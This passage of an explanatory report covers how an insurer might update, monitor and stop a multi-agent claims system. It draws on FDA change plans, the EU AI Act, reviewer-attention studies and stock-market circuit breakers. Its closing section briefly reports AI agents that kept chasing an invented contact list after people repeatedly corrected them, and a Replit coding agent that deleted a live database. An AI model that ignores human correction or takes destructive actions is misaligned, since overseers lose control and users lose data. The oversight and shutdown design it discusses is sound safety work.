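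If the new version still pays too many excluded claims on day 60, the insurer could send claims where the car's use is unclear to the adjusters and let the agents process the rest. A second vendor's model would be a more complete fallback, but only if the insurer had already validated it. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but an insurer would need to negotiate this well in advance.

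### Updating the system in waves

Defence engineers handle separate upgrade schedules with the wave model. Dahmann, Rebovich and colleagues divide it into six steps in *An Implementers' View of Systems Engineering for Systems of Systems*. Engineers start by setting out what the whole should achieve and which systems it will use. They then analyse how the whole works now, design how the parts should fit together, plan an update and carry it out. Finally, they continue the analysis, which feeds into the next update, so successive waves overlap.

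The timing of updates often depends on events outside the engineers' control, such as the development schedule of one important part. Changes that are not ready wait for the next update, an approach Dahmann and colleagues call the "bus stop". To reduce the disruption from each update, the NDIA working group suggests designing the system to isolate parts that change often, so that their changes do not spread, and to shelter parts that take a long time to test.

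For the claims system, this could mean updating all five agents together once a month, with exceptions for urgent faults. The vendor's retirement dates would set some deadlines. The repair shops' agents change often and without warning, so the insurer would use a fixed estimate format to isolate the system from those changes. The payment agent needs the slowest and most careful testing, so other agents' updates should not alter what it receives.

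The wave model allows the parts to have different owners, but the NDIA group's version assumes that some organisation is responsible for the whole. The insurer could meet that condition by appointing a system owner. Approved repair shops might agree to the monthly schedule, but a garage that has no agreement with the insurer has no reason to follow it.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will develop, test and release each one. It also assesses the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application,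 as long as it follows the agreed method. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its wider guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime is still a draft.

The insurer could write a similar plan for its own board. One entry might allow upgrading to a newer version of the same vendor's model if the system pays no more than 1 in 200 excluded claims, refers no more than 100 claims a day to adjusters and respects the $5,000 limit in every test. The update in the example would have failed on excluded claims, and nobody would have had to argue whether its better overall score made up for that. The plan could also save weeks because the board would already have agreed on what counts as a pass.

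This approach assumes that the organisation making the promise controls the change and can hold it back until the tests pass. The insurer can promise that for its own prompts, but not for an unannounced change to the vendor's software or a repair chain's new agent. It can still plan its response to those changes in advance. The plan might use a form of drift detection, in which software stops automatic payments if the system gets too many of a fixed set of test claims wrong.

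### Deciding when a changed system is a new one

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification." The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count. Much as with the FDA's plans, a company that describes its future changes early can avoid repeating the whole process.

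The claims system probably falls outside the high-risk rules, but the insurer could still use the test. Moving to a new model within limits set at the original approval would not be a substantial change. An unforeseen update that made the system pay too many excluded claims would be a substantial change, and so would letting the agents set a customer's next premium, even without a code change, because the purpose would be new.

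Small changes are harder to judge. Ten updates might each lower the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone to call substantial, but together lower it by two points. The insurer should therefore compare each new configuration with both the one it replaces and the last fully validated one. If the vendor has withdrawn the older model, testers will have to rely on its saved results.

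The Act's test assumes that one provider did the original assessment and can say what it foresaw. Passing the provider's duties to whoever modifies the system works when a company buys a finished system and alters it, but less well when a repair chain replaces its own agent. The chain has not touched the insurer's system, yet the replacement may change what the insurer pays.

The insurer could ask its approved shops for two weeks' notice before they replace an agent or change its instructions. A shop that tries to comply may still fail, because its vendor can update the agent's underlying model without telling the shop. The insurer has to assume that an agent at a shop outside the network may have changed since the last claim.

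## Monitoring and stopping the system in use

A repair shop's agent can change between claims, so the insurer has to keep gathering evidence for as long as it uses the system. It also needs a way to stop the agents if the evidence shows a problem.

### What to watch besides each agent's accuracy

*LumiMAS* (2025), which proposes a way to monitor groups of agents in real time, reports that one commercial product already records response times, cost, errors, tool use and reasoning that goes in circles. But an agent can respond quickly, cost little and show no errors while the insurer pays the wrong amount. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) distinguishes anomalies within an agent from anomalies between agents, and a business unit that monitors only its own agent will miss many of the second kind.

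The system owner could watch six things that belong to no single agent.

| Indicator | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of claims settled correctly, judged from the full file | Payments that satisfy every agent but not the policy |
| Disagreement among agents, and between agents and adjusters | A new fault, or a check that has stopped working |
| Claims that keep returning to the same agent | Loops |
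| Messages per claim | Agents that misunderstand one another |
| Total spending by claim, shop and day | Split invoices and many small overpayments |
| Actions that many agents take together | Prices rising at every shop at once |

A fall in disagreement can be a bad sign. If adjusters used to reject 6% of the agents' decisions and now reject 1%, the agents may have improved, or the adjusters may have stopped reading the files.

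### From a trace to an alarm

Suppose the special investigations unit tells the fraud agent to request a fresh estimate whenever the repair price on a claim changes by more than 1%. Meanwhile, some repair shops' agents start updating their parts prices every night. The fraud agent asks the intake agent for a new estimate, and the shop's agent supplies one at that day's prices. The coverage agent recalculates the amount owed, the fraud agent detects that the price has changed again, and the cycle can repeat for weeks.

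The driver is still waiting for her car, and the insurer breaks its own rule against leaving a claim undecided for more than ten working days, but no unit's dashboard shows a fault. The intake agent answers in seconds, the coverage agent's sums are right, the fraud agent follows its instructions, and every payment that goes out is correct.

The evidence is scattered over hundreds of entries in the trace. Software can turn the trace into an interaction graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each message. Few arrows repeat on a normal claim, but when a claim is circling, the same arrows appear five or ten times and form a closed path through the fraud agent, the intake agent, the shop's agent and the coverage agent. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes software that builds such a graph in near real time, compares it with expected patterns and grades its alerts by severity, confidence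 and likely impact. The software also traces anomalies that involve several points back to their origin.

One circling claim may mean nothing, so the alarm should depend on how many there are. Suppose the insurer's business has grown to 2,000 claims a day, of which 1%, or 20, normally go round more than twice. The daily count varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so an alarm set three standard deviations above normal goes off when the count passes 33. If the count rises by one every working day, that happens on day 14. An alarm based on the total for the last five days, which is normally 100, would be set at about 130 and go off on day 8.

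Someone also has to read the alarm, which nobody did at Knight Capital.

### How much attention the reviewers have

If the agents send 5% of the 2,000 daily claims to adjusters, who spend six minutes on each, the work takes

2,000 × 0.05 × 6 minutes = 600 minutes,

or ten hours of attention a day. Two adjusters could manage that if they did little else.

Suppose the insurer doubles its agents from five to ten, and the new agents refer as many claims as the old ones, without overlap. The adjusters then receive 200 claims a day, which take 20 hours to review at six minutes each. Each review may also take longer, because the number of pairs of agents that might exchange messages rises from 10 to 45. If each review takes nine minutes, the total is 30 hours, three times the original workload. If the insurer keeps the same two adjusters, they have three minutes for each claim.

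Small differences in accuracy can also greatly change the review workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 29.6% of one system's cases and 39.2% of the other's. At the insurer's volume, that gap would add 19 hours of review a day. Most organisations depend on such reviews. The same paper cites a study by Pan and colleagues, who found that 74% of 86 deployed agent systems rely mainly on human evaluation.

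More time does not guarantee better reviews. In another experiment the paper cites, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. An insurer that measured only speed and confidence would therefore overestimate how much the display helped.

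In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that reviewing an agent's work weakens the skills needed to review it, because people who mostly approve the work get less practice doing it themselves. They recommend enforcing breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and having them record their own decisions before seeing the agent's. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as writing essays with a language model, so it does not show how quickly a claims adjuster's judgement would decline.

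Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When referrals exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or wait for more reviewers. Automated rules can handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest. Reid and colleagues also suggest leaving some decisions for people to make from scratch, so that they keep their skills.

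### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An insurer can test whether its adjusters still notice mistakes by slipping claims with known errors into their queue. Suppose it adds five a day to the usual 100. Reviewing the extra claims takes half an hour a day, and software has to block payment on them. After 20 working days, the adjusters have caught 78 of the 100 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 69% to 85%.

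The catch rate also helps to estimate how many faults the adjusters missed. If they found 31 real faults in the same period, the true number was probably about 40 (31 / 0.78), so they missed about nine. Suppose the workload then doubles, the time for each claim halves, and the catch rate falls to 55%. The adjusters would miss 36 of 80 real faults. These estimates hold only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

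Reviewers will probably have a low catch rate when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that training does not remove the effect, and that it also appears among radiologists and airport screeners. Reading a claim file is different from searching an image, but an adjuster who approves 98 files out of 100 is similarly tempted to expect nothing wrong.

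Planting errors is a more reliable way to measure the catch rate than to raise it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve the detection of rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen every image. If the catch rate is too low, the insurer should probably reduce the load or add a second reader instead of planting more errors.

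Some signals are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to judge staff. Adjusters who know they are being timed can also leave a file open without reading it, which makes the review look longer than it was.

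### Limits, delays and shutdown

Some controls reduce the damage even when nobody has noticed a problem. A step limit would have contained the circling claims, for example by sending each one to an adjuster after its third round. Such limits are common. In Pan and colleagues' study, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. A spending limit contains costs, and it should apply to the whole system as well as to each claim.

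How much of a loss a waiting period before payment prevents depends on how quickly the insurer stops the fault. Suppose a fault causes λ wrong payments an hour at an average cost of c each, the insurer takes T hours to stop it, and the bank holds every payment for D hours. The insurer can then cancel the payments from the last D hours, so

loss = λ × c × max(0, T − D).

If a fault causes four wrong payments of $500 each an hour and lasts 48 hours, it costs $96,000 without a payment delay and $48,000 with a 24-hour delay. If nobody finds the fault for a month, the delay saves the same $48,000 out of a loss of $1.44 million. The delay also makes honest shops wait an extra day for every payment.

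Stopping the orchestrator may not stop the agents it has started. Suppose it creates a helper agent for each claim to follow up with the repair shop. If someone shuts down only the orchestrator, hundreds of helpers may go on negotiating unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass a shutdown signal to all the agents it created, that every agent have a maximum lifespan, and that the platform cap the number running at once. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026) similarly says that users expect cancellation to stop the work itself. Microsoft also tells customers who run agents on its platform that they must still show that the whole system behaves correctly.

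Rollback returns the agents, including their memories, to a state saved before the fault. It cannot unsend a message to a driver, so the insurer needs a list of every action the agents have taken outside the system since that state was saved, and someone to correct each one.

Stopping the system completely also causes harm. The adjusters can review only 100 of the 2,000 claims that arrive each day, so after one week without agents, nearly 10,000 drivers would be waiting. Reid and colleagues therefore favour circuit breakers with several levels, which slow a system before they halt it. The insurer's circuit breaker might compare each hour's payments with the usual amount for that hour.

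| Payments in the past hour | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times the usual amount | Alerts the system owner and slows new payments |
| Twice the usual amount | Holds every payment above $1,000 for an adjuster |
| Three times the usual amount | Stops all payments until the system owner restarts them |

This breaker would catch a runaway agent within hours but would miss the circling claims and a slow rise in repair prices. Detecting those requires indicators that cover weeks.

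### The Flash Crash of 2010

Stock markets have used circuit breakers since 1988, after shares fell almost 23% in one day in October 1987. These markets show what a circuit breaker needs when the participants have different owners.

On 6 May 2010, American share and futures prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators later concluded that a trader had set off the crash by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The trader's program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when trading was heavier. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) nevertheless found "no one culprit". Chilton, then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, pointed to bad economic news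 and a shortage of buyers, and described how traders spread the disruption to other markets within minutes.

Two exchanges had their own automatic pauses. In Chicago, software stopped trading in E-mini contracts for five seconds, and the price then rebounded. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders could move to other exchanges, which kept trading the same shares at full speed. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported disagreement about whether the New York pause calmed prices or made them worse by driving orders to places with fewer buyers. About 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price, and some traded at one cent.

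A breaker covering every exchange existed but did not trip. Its lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and even that would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m., about when the crash began. An earlier version was too sensitive because its thresholds were fixed numbers of points, which became smaller percentages of the index as it rose. In October 1997 it closed the markets early after a fall of about 7%. The insurer's breaker avoids that problem by using multiples of normal spending, provided the figure for normal spending does not gradually rise along with a fault.

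In 2012 the SEC approved new thresholds for halting trading, set at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the broader S&P 500, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. A 7% or 13% fall before 3:25 p.m. halts trading across all markets for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes them for the day. The SEC also approved price bands for individual shares, which prevent trades outside the band. The previous breakers were triggered only after a trade had happened, and sometimes by a mistaken one.

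The new market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the breaker worked as intended and seemed to calm the market. The group consisted of exchanges, the brokers' regulator and advisers from trading firms, so it was partly judging its members' own rules. A pause gives people time to think but does not remove their reasons for selling, and on three of the four days the index still closed more than 7% down.

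### Why a breaker is hard to build across companies

The market-wide circuit breaker depends on a signal that everyone accepts, rules that bind every exchange, and regular practice. The systems that distribute market data run tests four times a year. Coordination still took decades, and the Chicago exchange did not bring its overnight limit on futures into line with the 7% threshold for shares until October 2020.

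No signal reveals a problem with repair prices across insurers, and no one has the authority to stop it at all of them. Suppose a repair chain's agent raises the prices it charges each of five insurers by 1% a month. To each insurer, the increase looks like ordinary inflation, and none can see what the other four are charged. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap, in which an organisation has a full view of its own agents but can't see the wider pattern they belong to. If one insurer notices and stops paying, the chain can bill the other four at the same prices, much as orders in 2010 could move to exchanges that were still open.

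A marketplace that connects insurers with repair shops could fill the gap if it published an average price that reveals no single shop's figures and if its terms let it slow or suspend every agent when that average jumps. Someone would still have to decide when trading restarts and who compensates a driver whose repair stopped halfway. If a shop has signed no agreement, the insurer can stop only its own agents.

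### How long failures last

There is little public evidence on how quickly organisations detect failures among agents. One detailed case comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents searched for the list over four days, each spending more than eight hours on it, before a person ended the search. People had already noticed the mistake and repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but this did not stop them.

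Some faults in Anthropic's products lasted longer, from two weeks to about a month before repair, but none arose between agents. Any list of known failures also makes detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out the faults that nobody has found yet.

Public incident databases do little to fill the gap. Reid and colleagues note that they record harm only once it becomes public, which favours dramatic cases such as the coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database. Companies seldom publish the smaller failures they catch themselves, because they want to protect their reputations. No database collects these failures, so an insurer cannot look up how often agents lose a fact in a handoff or how long such faults usually last.

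The insurer can at least keep its own record of failures, including near misses, and ask its approved shops to share theirs. For each failure, the record should show when it began, when the first alarm came, when a person understood the problem, and when the agents stopped. If most of the delay falls between the alarm and the stop, better detection software will not shorten it much, and the insurer should look instead at who has the authority to stop the system.
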